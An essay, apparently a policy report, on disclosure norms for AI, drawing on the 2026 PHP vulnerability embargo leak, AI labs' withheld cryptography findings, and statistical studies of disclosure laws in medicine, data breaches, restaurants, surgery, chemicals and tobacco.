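About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, and in October 2026 its developers had to fix two flaws that could let attackers take over a server without a password. They planned to publish the patches at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. Until then everyone who knew was under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set time. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of how this went wrong:

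| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media, with some false details |
| 19:30 | The PHP project brings the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif, a security company that had reported one of the flaws, publishes a video of the attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that distributes software, releases a version containing the fix |
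| 14:00 | The new agreed time for everyone else |

One of the first people to post the reference numbers was a consultant who wanted to warn others to be ready. The news was under embargo, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant's contact had said there was no embargo, because her own contact had told her so.

Chainguard deliberately shipped the fix early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified doing so. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. The evidence is hard to judge. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak, but also reports that mass activity began only after the patches came out. Chainguard's customers were protected six hours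 before everyone else, but attackers could use that time to study the fix. The embargo was not legally binding, so the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, could only criticise the company.

Distributors had to know in advance, or their users would have waited for a packaged patch while attackers read the published one. But every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 recipients and about 87 per cent with 200.

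Developers needed most of the usual 90-day disclosure period to fix the more serious flaw. Calif reported it on 11 August, 72 days before the planned release, and it was difficult to fix without breaking other software. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in concluding that AI has made the 90-day period pointless. But the period assumes that attackers probably won't find the same flaw in the meantime, and that assumption is now less safe. Calif was using AI, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025, while the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 days to 43. The period of secrecy may therefore need to be shorter to stay ahead of attackers, but longer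 to give defenders time to patch.

The worse delay came before anyone outside the project knew of the flaw. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024. Nobody could show that it was exploitable, every possible fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not choose one. Work stopped and restarted for months. No deadline applied because no outsider had reported the flaw, and the Cyber Resilience Act would not have required a report because nobody was known to be exploiting it. AI developers find many of their models' problems themselves, so a norm that sets a deadline only after an outsider's report would miss such cases.

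More reporting also brings more noise. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 genuine flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI now helps the team sort reports, but a person still makes each decision.

The harm was smaller than people had feared. Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution, including the one where Australia's cyber agency had posted its advice on the flaws. About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated, since a real attack is harder than a demonstration. Emergency patching may also have limited the harm, but nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

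The security company Cisco Talos suggested that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP servers might go unpatched (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). By contrast, a developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can fix a problem for every user at once, so it seldom needs months of secrecy. Once people have downloaded a model, however, the developer cannot make them replace it, and publishing a way around its safeguards helps attackers for as long as anyone uses it.

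### Findings too dangerous to publish

A more difficult case arose six weeks later, on 5 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

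The fix here is to replace the affected cryptography with newer "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems, but now expect to finish in the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would be reckless if most banks and hospitals needed longer.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while people assess them and prepare defences. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside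 one country or a few laboratories. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The companies' statement defended continuing the research.

By Goldwasser's argument, secrecy is also useful only for a limited time. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third may do the same and not tell anyone. The public warning is therefore valuable even without the details, because it gives organisations a reason to start replacing their systems now.

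Anthropic had been more open when the danger was smaller. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November the company showed a third set of findings, about some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, to several cryptographers before publishing. Even this short delay caused trouble. People who hear that a secret exists, but not how serious it is, may assume the worst. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, recounts how rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread until the papers came out and a panel of cryptographers found no practical break of the standards in use.

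Publishing less when a finding could do more damage is sensible, but in December it left outsiders with little to check. They cannot tell whether "promptly" meant a day or three months, or whether the companies withheld more than they needed to. The government is not a neutral judge either, since the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems. Those with the closest connections heard first, and a small bank had to act on their word. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, was among the companies briefed, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the matter very serious but said he could not yet share all the details, according to Proto Thema's *Τι φοβούνται οι δημιουργοί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης;*.

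A disclosure norm for AI therefore has to specify who learns what, and when. Most incident reports can be published within days, because the date of a break-in and the victim's name are of little use to attackers. Details of a working attack should go first to the people who can fix the flaw. Meanwhile, the developer could publish a notice like Google's, with the dates of the report and the next update, and give a sealed account to an outside body that can later judge whether the secrecy was justified. Anthropic and OpenAI might object that the dates would help rivals or spies work out what their models can do. That is a reason to withhold the dates from the public for a while, but at least one independent reviewer should still see them.

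## What statistical studies of disclosure rules have found

The histories of aviation, medicines and software show how disclosure rules can work or fail, but they are poor evidence of how often either happens, because people tend to choose which cases to write about by how they ended. Suppose 40 industries wait to adopt disclosure rules and four of them have a disaster, while ten adopt rules early and one has a disaster. The risk is 10 per cent in both groups, but a historian who studies only the disasters will find that four out of five happened in industries that waited.

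If an industry with an early rule turns out to be safer, the rule may also have had little to do with it. Countries that regulate early are often rich and have capable officials, who might have kept people safe in other ways. The timing of a rule also depends on politics and on the kind of harm, since a plane crash gets a legislature's attention sooner than a hidden software flaw.

A comparison group removes some of these doubts. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024) gives a simple example using American laws that require companies to tell people whose personal data they lose. Between 2006 and 2007, as Colorado's law took effect, reports of identity theft there fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people. In New Mexico, which had no such law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 reports per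 100,000 people. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both states equally, such as a national wave of fraud, but not other changes that occurred only in Colorado.

### Did registering trials make medical journals more honest?

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues published a study of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving more than 12,000 patients. Drug companies have to give the FDA all their trials of a new drug to get it approved, so the researchers could use the agency's files as a complete list and look for each trial in the journals. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises their findings. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 had never been published and 11 had been published with a positive spin. In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials appeared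 to have succeeded, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's assessment. The journals also made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

That study measured the problem but did not test a remedy. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) came closer to doing so by repeating the analysis for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. By then leading journals and Congress had begun to require companies to register trials in advance. The share of negative trials that companies reported straightforwardly had risen from 11 to 47 per cent. The published results still overstated the drugs' effect, but by about half as much as before, and the researchers found no such bias for the two newest drugs.

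Of the 30 newer trials that Turner and colleagues list, 22 have a registry number, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form. Six of the eight without a number never appeared. We would expect this if registration makes it harder to pretend that a trial never happened. But the unregistered trials were probably also older, and companies were meanwhile facing lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden results. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but accept that much of the improvement might have happened without them. The main weakness is the sample, since the rise to 47 per cent is based on 15 negative trials from a few companies.

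Companies also found ways to publish a trial without revealing its result. According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 32 of the 74 older trials had no article of their own. Nine of these were missing altogether, and the other 23 appeared in articles that combined several trials, usually without giving each one's result on the original question. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine contributed to 44 such articles. Publishing trials this way would have satisfied a rule that required only that they be "published".

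Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a different effect of registration, a fall in the share of trials that appear successful. Researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance can't measure a dozen things and then emphasise the one that improved. They examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

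There is some reason to think registration caused part of this large drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one, so researchers could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials if they had still been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

However, every trial in the later group was registered before publication and none in the earlier group was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add. The outcomes that trials measured also changed. According to the list of trials, ten of the 17 early successes measured outcomes such as weight, blood pressure or the condition of an artery. Drugs can usually change these more easily than they can prevent deaths. Only four of the 25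 later trials used a main outcome of that kind. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show cause, although people often cite the study as if it did.

### A legal duty that many ignored

Posting a trial's results takes more effort than registering the trial, and American law has had less success in getting sponsors to do it. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre published a count of the trials whose results were legally due on the government's register. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that only 1,722 of these 4,209 trials (41 per cent) had met the one-year deadline. About 64 per cent had posted results at all, whether on time or late. The count has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many sponsors would have posted results without the law.

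Later research is no more encouraging. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64 per cent of them in advance and posted summary results for 46 per cent. The law leaves out many kinds of study, including behavioural ones and the earliest drug trials, so these figures do not measure lawbreaking. They do suggest that many academics had not adopted the habit of registering trials and posting results for its own sake.

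Turner and colleagues estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines under the law that it had not, and they blame a lack of political will. Drug companies obeyed the law more often than government-funded researchers did, even though companies have more commercial reason to hide a failure. Companies probably do better because they employ people to meet such deadlines and need to stay on good terms with the FDA.

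Stanford University's medical school improved its compliance without any fines. Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018) report in *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* that the school's record turned around within 17 months after it set up a central compliance office and began sending department heads regular reports. Stanford staff wrote this account of their own success, and federal funders were tightening their rules at about the same time. Still, researchers who miss a deadline plausibly worry more about their department head finding out than about a fine that nobody imposes.

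### Telling people that their data is gone

Data breach disclosure laws allow better comparisons because American states adopted them at different times. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, by which time 45 states had a law.

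A comparison like this is unreliable if states pass laws because identity theft is rising. In a working version of the paper, which put the reduction at 5.7 per cent, Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft adopted laws no sooner than others. They quote Joe Simitian, who co-wrote California's pioneering law and credited its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and several other accidents. Bills took from about two months to 30 months to go from filing to taking effect. This haphazard timing is useful to statisticians because it makes the laws' effects easier to separate from existing trends in identity theft.

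The 5.7 per cent estimate is still fragile, with a margin of error that runs from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent. In 2008, using data only up to 2007, the same researchers had found "no statistically significant effect", according to HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* noted at the time that the average reduction was just 2 per cent. Someone reviewing the evidence five years after California's law took effect could reasonably have concluded that such laws did nothing.

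The main weakness is measuring identity theft by complaints, because a notification law may make people more alert to the crime and so produce more complaints even if there is less of it. Most identity theft also has nothing to do with a company's breach, and a firm that improves its security because of California's law protects its customers in Nevada as well. These problems would tend to hide a real benefit.

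Kesari extended the data to 2020 and compared individual provisions. For each state that adopted a provision, he built a "synthetic" state, a weighted average of states without the provision that matched the adopting state's figures before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the real and synthetic states' figures after adoption.

| What the law requires or allows | Change in identity theft reports |
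|---|---|
| Telling the people affected (the basic law) | −5.6% |
| Also telling a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Also telling credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Meeting a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Reporting stolen encrypted data if the thief could unlock it | −11.5% |
| Lawsuits by the people affected | −3.4% |
| Reporting breaches even when the company thinks the risk is low | +4.9% |

It would be a mistake to copy the top performers from this table into an AI law. Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones. Kesari discusses a study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff in which deadlines and encryption rules were associated with more identity theft. He also cites Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, who found that the laws reduced neither breaches nor identity theft. But *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that companies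 had significantly fewer breaches once a law covered them, and were more likely to appoint executives who specialised in technology.

Kesari found that notifying regulators and credit agencies helps, as did Sullivan and Maniff. This makes sense because a regulator can investigate and a credit agency can watch for fraud, whereas the typical customer does very little. Romanosky and colleagues note that after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring. In a separate survey, 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored the letters telling them of a breach.

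Customers don't seem to punish companies much either. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that thieves had stolen card details from Home Depot, a chain of hardware stores. The company later put the number at 56 million cards. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied debit card sales at 302 of its stores over 20 weeks. They reasoned that angry customers could leave most easily if the rival chain Lowe's had a store nearby, so they compared the 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the other 114. They found no sign that sales fell.

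The sales figures were so noisy that a 15 per cent drop would have been hard to rule out. The number of visits is more informative, and makes a drop of much more than 5 per cent unlikely. But the study covered only one company, and customers may be more forgiving about a stolen card number, which a bank can replace, than about medical records. Breach laws can also work through regulators, lawsuits and the cost of sending millions of letters, so Hydari and colleagues go too far in concluding that the laws may be ineffective because customers don't enforce them.

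Still, if shoppers kept going to the store that had lost their own card numbers, customers are unlikely to leave an AI developer because its model broke into someone else's server.

### Do vendors patch faster when everyone knows?

Researchers have also tried to measure whether making flaws public leads software companies to fix them sooner. Security researchers now give companies deadlines based on this idea. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied flaws from the early 2000s and estimated that once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day.

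Raw figures can make disclosure appear to slow patching. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post that re-examines data from Arora's group, shows that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those that only the vendor knew about. The post suggests, plausibly, that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. The faster patching would then be due to the flaws' severity rather than to secrecy.

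After a rough adjustment for severity, the post concludes that patches take 35 per cent longer when a flaw is kept private. This appears to be a misreading, because a higher number means a faster patch in the kind of model it uses. On average, the adjusted result still shows faster patches after private reports, although the direction reverses for flaws from 2003. The post therefore does not confirm the published finding. The main weakness of any such study is that people do not choose at random which flaws to publish. Someone may go public because a patch is nearly ready, or because the vendor has ignored them for months.

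### Restaurants and surgeons

Two studies from 2003 have become the standard examples of disclosure going well and going badly. In the successful case, Los Angeles County introduced a rule on restaurant hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared inspection scores before and after the rule, and compared the county's hospital admissions for food poisoning with those in the rest of California. Scores rose, diners began to favour cleaner restaurants, and admissions fell by about 20 per cent.

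The finding on admissions has not held up. People had cited the study for 16 years as proof that disclosure saves lives, but in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that it had used a poor comparison group. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, and admissions then fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, as the inspection scores suggest, but inspectors award those scores and may be reluctant to deny a restaurant an A.

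In the bad example, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon, in the early 1990s. New York's results looked excellent at first. Researchers there reported that the death rate, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite asked what happened to the patients who did not get an operation. They used records of elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states that had report cards with the rest of the country. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which was probably good, but overall the sickest did worse and costs rose. The study's main weakness is that it covers only two states and the first few years, when hospitals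 were still adjusting. Dranove and colleagues accepted that the cards might do more good later.

A surgeon's published death rate can fall even as more patients die. In a hypothetical example, a surgeon has 90 routine patients, each with a 2 per cent risk of dying in surgery, and ten very sick ones, each with a 20 per cent risk. If she operates on all of them, her expected death rate is 3.8 per cent. If she turns away the ten, it falls to 2 per cent. But if those ten have a 40 per cent risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all hundred patients rise from 3.8 to 5.8. Adjusting the rates for how sick the patients are reduces the temptation to turn away the sickest, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that the formula leaves out.

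AI developers could respond in the same way. If a law made them publish the share of test runs in which a model broke its rules, the simplest way to improve the figure would be to run easier tests. A developer that tested its model most rigorously would also appear to have the worst one. Such a law would need to require developers to disclose which tests they ran and how many, or have someone outside the company choose the tests.

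### Which disclosure rules get better with age

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that a policy works when the information becomes part of how people already make decisions, and when the organisations that publish it notice those decisions and respond. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window reaches diners while they are choosing where to eat. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 and dropped in 2011 did much worse, because they didn't tell people where the danger was or what to do about it.

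Company accounts are their leading example of a policy that improved. Graham recalls in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a later essay on AI, that the American laws of 1933 and 1934 at first required no standard format and left out railways and banks. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called them "a modest first installment". Investors then pressed for more, and many companies also found the figures useful. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to earn a living from the system, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises.

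Since 1975, banks have had to report where they make mortgage loans, and community groups used the figures to challenge banks that neglected poor neighbourhoods. In 1989 Congress also required banks to report applicants' race and income, which made discrimination easier to spot.

The accounts that American labour unions have had to file since 1959 fared worse. The main form changed little for over 40 years, and for most of that time a member who wanted to read a filing usually had to ask for a paper copy. No profession had developed around union accounts, few members were pushing for better ones, and union leaders had little reason to disclose more than the law required.

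Fung, Graham and Weil conclude that a disclosure policy tends to improve when organised groups represent its users and at least some of the disclosing organisations also benefit. Otherwise, the people who bear the cost of reporting follow the policy more closely than those who might use the reports, and gradually get their way. These judgements come from case studies, so they share the weaknesses of other histories, but comparing failures with successes is better than studying disasters alone.

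The statistical studies mostly support the view that disclosure changes behaviour when outsiders can compare the information, when someone with power over the discloser uses it, and when somebody enforces the rule. Articles that pooled several antidepressant trials made the trials hard to compare, and the government barely enforced the law on posting trial results. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes or whether a rule could work without one of them.

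### The missing evidence on timing

None of these studies tests a rule introduced before an industry had matured, which is the case that matters for AI. Restaurants, heart surgery, drug trials and retail chains were all mature when the rules arrived, with settled habits and interests to protect. The studies therefore show that late rules can still change behaviour, which is mildly reassuring for people who want to wait, but not whether the same rules would have worked better 20 years earlier.

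Kesari suggests that states which adopted breach laws late may have gained less from them than the first states did. This is the nearest thing to evidence on timing. Reports of identity theft rose in Texas and Florida after their laws, for instance. But he thinks national companies may already have raised their standards everywhere to satisfy the first states, leaving less for later laws to achieve. If so, the late states lost nothing by adopting theirs late, because other states had acted first.

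To isolate the value of acting early, researchers would need to compare similar industries that got the same rule at different ages, with the timing unrelated to how dangerous each industry was. Legislatures are unlikely to pass rules in this way. Even comparing states would be difficult for AI, because a few developers serve the whole country and a law in one state can change what they do in the others.

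Comparing AI before and after a rule will also be difficult unless someone records what happens beforehand. Romanosky and colleagues warn against judging breach laws by the number of known breaches, because that number rises when companies have to start reporting them. An AI incident law would probably have the same effect, so incidents could seem to surge in its first years even if they weren't becoming more common. To find out whether such a law worked, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on it, such as how often models misbehave in a fixed set of tests that an outside body starts running before the law takes effect.

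## How weak norms become fixed, and how some stayed open to revision

A poor disclosure norm does little lasting damage if people can easily replace it. Path dependence explains why early choices tend to persist, but people drafting a rule also need to know who would keep a bad one in place, and how. Research on workplace discrimination, negligence, chemicals, cigarettes and spaceflight points to five ways that weak norms become fixed. Some weak or mistaken rules did get replaced, and the histories of steamboat boilers and genetic engineering help explain why.

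### Judges accept what companies design

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to prevent it. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that lawyers assured employers these procedures would protect them in court, then made the same argument to judges. Judges gradually came to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law came partly from the organisations it was supposed to control.

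Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, measured how often judges relied on a company procedure without seriously asking whether it worked. Law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. In the lower courts, judges did this in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s.

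In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under company policy, she had to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and the company did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws and still counted the policy in the company's favour.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to see who won. Each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee with an otherwise even chance would have a 25 per cent chance after one such procedure and a 10 per cent chance after two. The fall was almost as large as for procedures that the judge had examined and found adequate.

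A judge who has already decided for the employer might mention its policy only to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but doubt it explains everything, because the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The employees in these cases may also have had weaker evidence. A lawyer who could show that a grievance procedure was a sham would normally say so, and the judge would then be more likely to examine it. The study is better evidence that judges stopped asking about these procedures than that this caused employees to lose.

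Some company procedures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research that found hiring and promotion goals raised the number of women and minority managers when someone held the company to them, while diversity training did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, raises a question her theory leaves open: when might largely symbolic procedures become effective?

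An AI developer's safety framework could end up serving the same function as a grievance procedure. If regulators and judges treated its existence as proof of care, the developer would have little reason to improve it. A disclosure rule can reduce this danger by requiring the developer to report the framework's results, such as how often it led the developer to delay a release or change a safeguard.

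### Common practice becomes the measure of care

In a negligence case, an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it usually treats common practice in the defendant's trade as strong evidence of what is reasonable. A weak norm can therefore protect everyone who follows it. For example, AI developers mostly disclose information about a model when they release it, so a developer that said nothing about a dangerous internal model could argue that it had followed normal practice.

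Medicine has gone furthest in this direction, because American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma after her eye doctors failed to test her for it. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, but Washington State's Supreme Court held the doctors liable anyway because the test was cheap and harmless. The state legislature passed a law the next year meant to restore professional custom as the standard.

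The best-known limit on custom comes from the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues apply to AI. In March 1928, the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Four other tows on the route took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a radio weather report. The Hooper and Montrose continued into a gale, and each lost a barge. The only radios on board were the crew's own, and none worked.

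Only one shipping line on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

Hand found that there was no custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not, though people often quote the opinion as if he had overruled one. He said that in such a case a court could side with the more careful owners, and he stressed that a good radio was cheap and fairly reliable. An AI developer that publishes more than its rivals therefore helps future courts by showing that fuller disclosure is practical. If every developer kept quiet, a judge would have to work out alone what they could safely have published.

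Kierans and colleagues expect voluntary standards to gain legal force. If that happens, a company that followed a poor standard would cite it in its defence.

### The chemicals that were already on sale

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule. It makes a law easier to pass, because the companies with the most to lose keep what they have. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made existing chemicals so hard to regulate that the effect was similar, though it did not formally exempt them.

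The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing chemicals under the act in 1979, when about 62,000 were already on the market. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Senate that the EPA had since ordered tests on fewer than 200 of them. The agency had banned or restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

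The main reason was that the EPA had to produce the evidence. Before it could make a company test a chemical, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people were likely to be exposed to large amounts of it. Often it couldn't show this without the test results it was trying to get. Each testing rule took between two and ten years. If the results were alarming, the EPA had to meet an even higher standard of proof to restrict the chemical.

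GAO's 2013 follow-up, *Chemical Regulation*, gives asbestos as an example of the difficulty. The EPA banned most uses of it in 1989, and a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The judges accepted that asbestos was hazardous but thought the agency had not properly considered milder measures, such as warning labels.

The law handled new chemicals somewhat better. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making one, although it did not have to test it first. By 2006 the agency had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals. Many of those actions were modest, and the agency often had to guess at a chemical's dangers from its resemblance to others. Even so, the notice gave the EPA a chance to act before manufacturing began, which it never had with the older chemicals.

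Companies also claimed confidentiality for some of the information in about 95 per cent of these notices, and the EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of the claims. Much of the knowledge about chemicals that the law was meant to produce therefore stayed with the companies, and state officials who wanted the information to plan for chemical emergencies could not get it.

Congress finally rewrote the act in 2016, and Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) describe the changes in *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*. The EPA must always have at least 20 existing chemicals under evaluation, and has up to seven years to take each one from selection to a final rule. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. Claims of confidentiality generally expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. A lack of information about a new chemical is now a sufficient reason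 to regulate it.

Since then the agency has regulated ten existing chemicals, and it had 42 more in some stage of review at the end of 2025. Marrapese and colleagues count only one enforceable rule on an existing chemical in the previous 40 years. GAO counts five, probably because it includes rules that did not remain fully in force, such as the asbestos ban. On either count the pace has risen from almost nothing. The EPA still misses its deadlines, according to a 2026 forecast by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. A court has ordered it to finish ten evaluations by 31 December 2026, and its new asbestos ban was back before the same appeals court this year, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

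The Drug Efficacy Study was slow, but it had an advantage over this system because drug companies had to prove that their old products worked or lose the right to sell them. A disclosure law for AI could similarly let developers keep running their existing models but require them to report on those models by a fixed date. If the law covered only new models, developers would never have to examine the ones already in use.

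### A weak national warning displaces stronger ones

Preemption occurs when a higher government's rule displaces the rules of lower ones. The classic American example is the federal law on cigarette warnings, although the first stronger rule it displaced was also federal.

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee reported that smoking was a serious health hazard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then ordered that, from the start of 1965, every pack and advertisement warn that smoking is dangerous and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". New York and other states were preparing their own rules. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Cipollone v Liggett Group, Inc* (Stevens, 1992), Congress asked the FTC to hold off, and in July 1965 it passed a law requiring packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law barred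 federal, state and local bodies from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any at all in advertisements.

Popova, Massey and Giordano (2024), in *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, attribute both the soft wording and the ban on other rules to industry pressure. The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman, of the History website, that tobacco companies preferred Congress to the agencies because Congress was friendlier to them. The companies could also reasonably argue for one national label, since fifty different ones would have been expensive to print and confusing to read, but Congress could have used the FTC's stronger warning as that label.

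*Compromise or Capitulation?* argues that the tobacco companies were the long-run winners from the 1965 law, because the warning label gave them a defence when sick smokers sued. Rose Cipollone, who started smoking in 1942, died of lung cancer in 1984. A jury found that the manufacturer Liggett had failed in its duty to warn her before 1966. The lower courts had ruled out claims based on what the company said or left unsaid once the federal label was on the pack. The Supreme Court later decided that the 1965 law did not block such claims, but that a more broadly worded 1969 law blocked some of them.

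The only part of the 1965 law with an expiry date was its ban on requiring warnings in advertisements, which was to lapse on 1 July 1969. As the date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, the broadcasting regulator proposed to take cigarette commercials off the air, and several states prepared to act. Congress had to respond, and its new law banned the commercials, changed the warning's wording from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous", and left the FTC free to require warnings in printed advertisements, which it did in 1972. In exchange, the companies got a ban on state regulation of cigarette advertising on health grounds, with no expiry date.

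Since then the text has changed only once, when four new warnings replaced the old one in 1985. In 2009 Congress ordered nine stronger warnings with pictures, but lawsuits have kept them off packs. The latest version of the FDA's rule had 11 warnings, and on 18 August 2026 a federal appeals court kept it on hold, so packs still carry the 1985 warnings. According to Tobacco Reporter's *5th Circuit Blocks FDA’s 11 Graphic Cigarette Warnings* (2026), the court said the FDA may require the nine that Congress wrote and "no more". However, the judges found only that the companies were likely to win on this point, as FBT Gibbons' *FDA’s Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold* (2026) explains.

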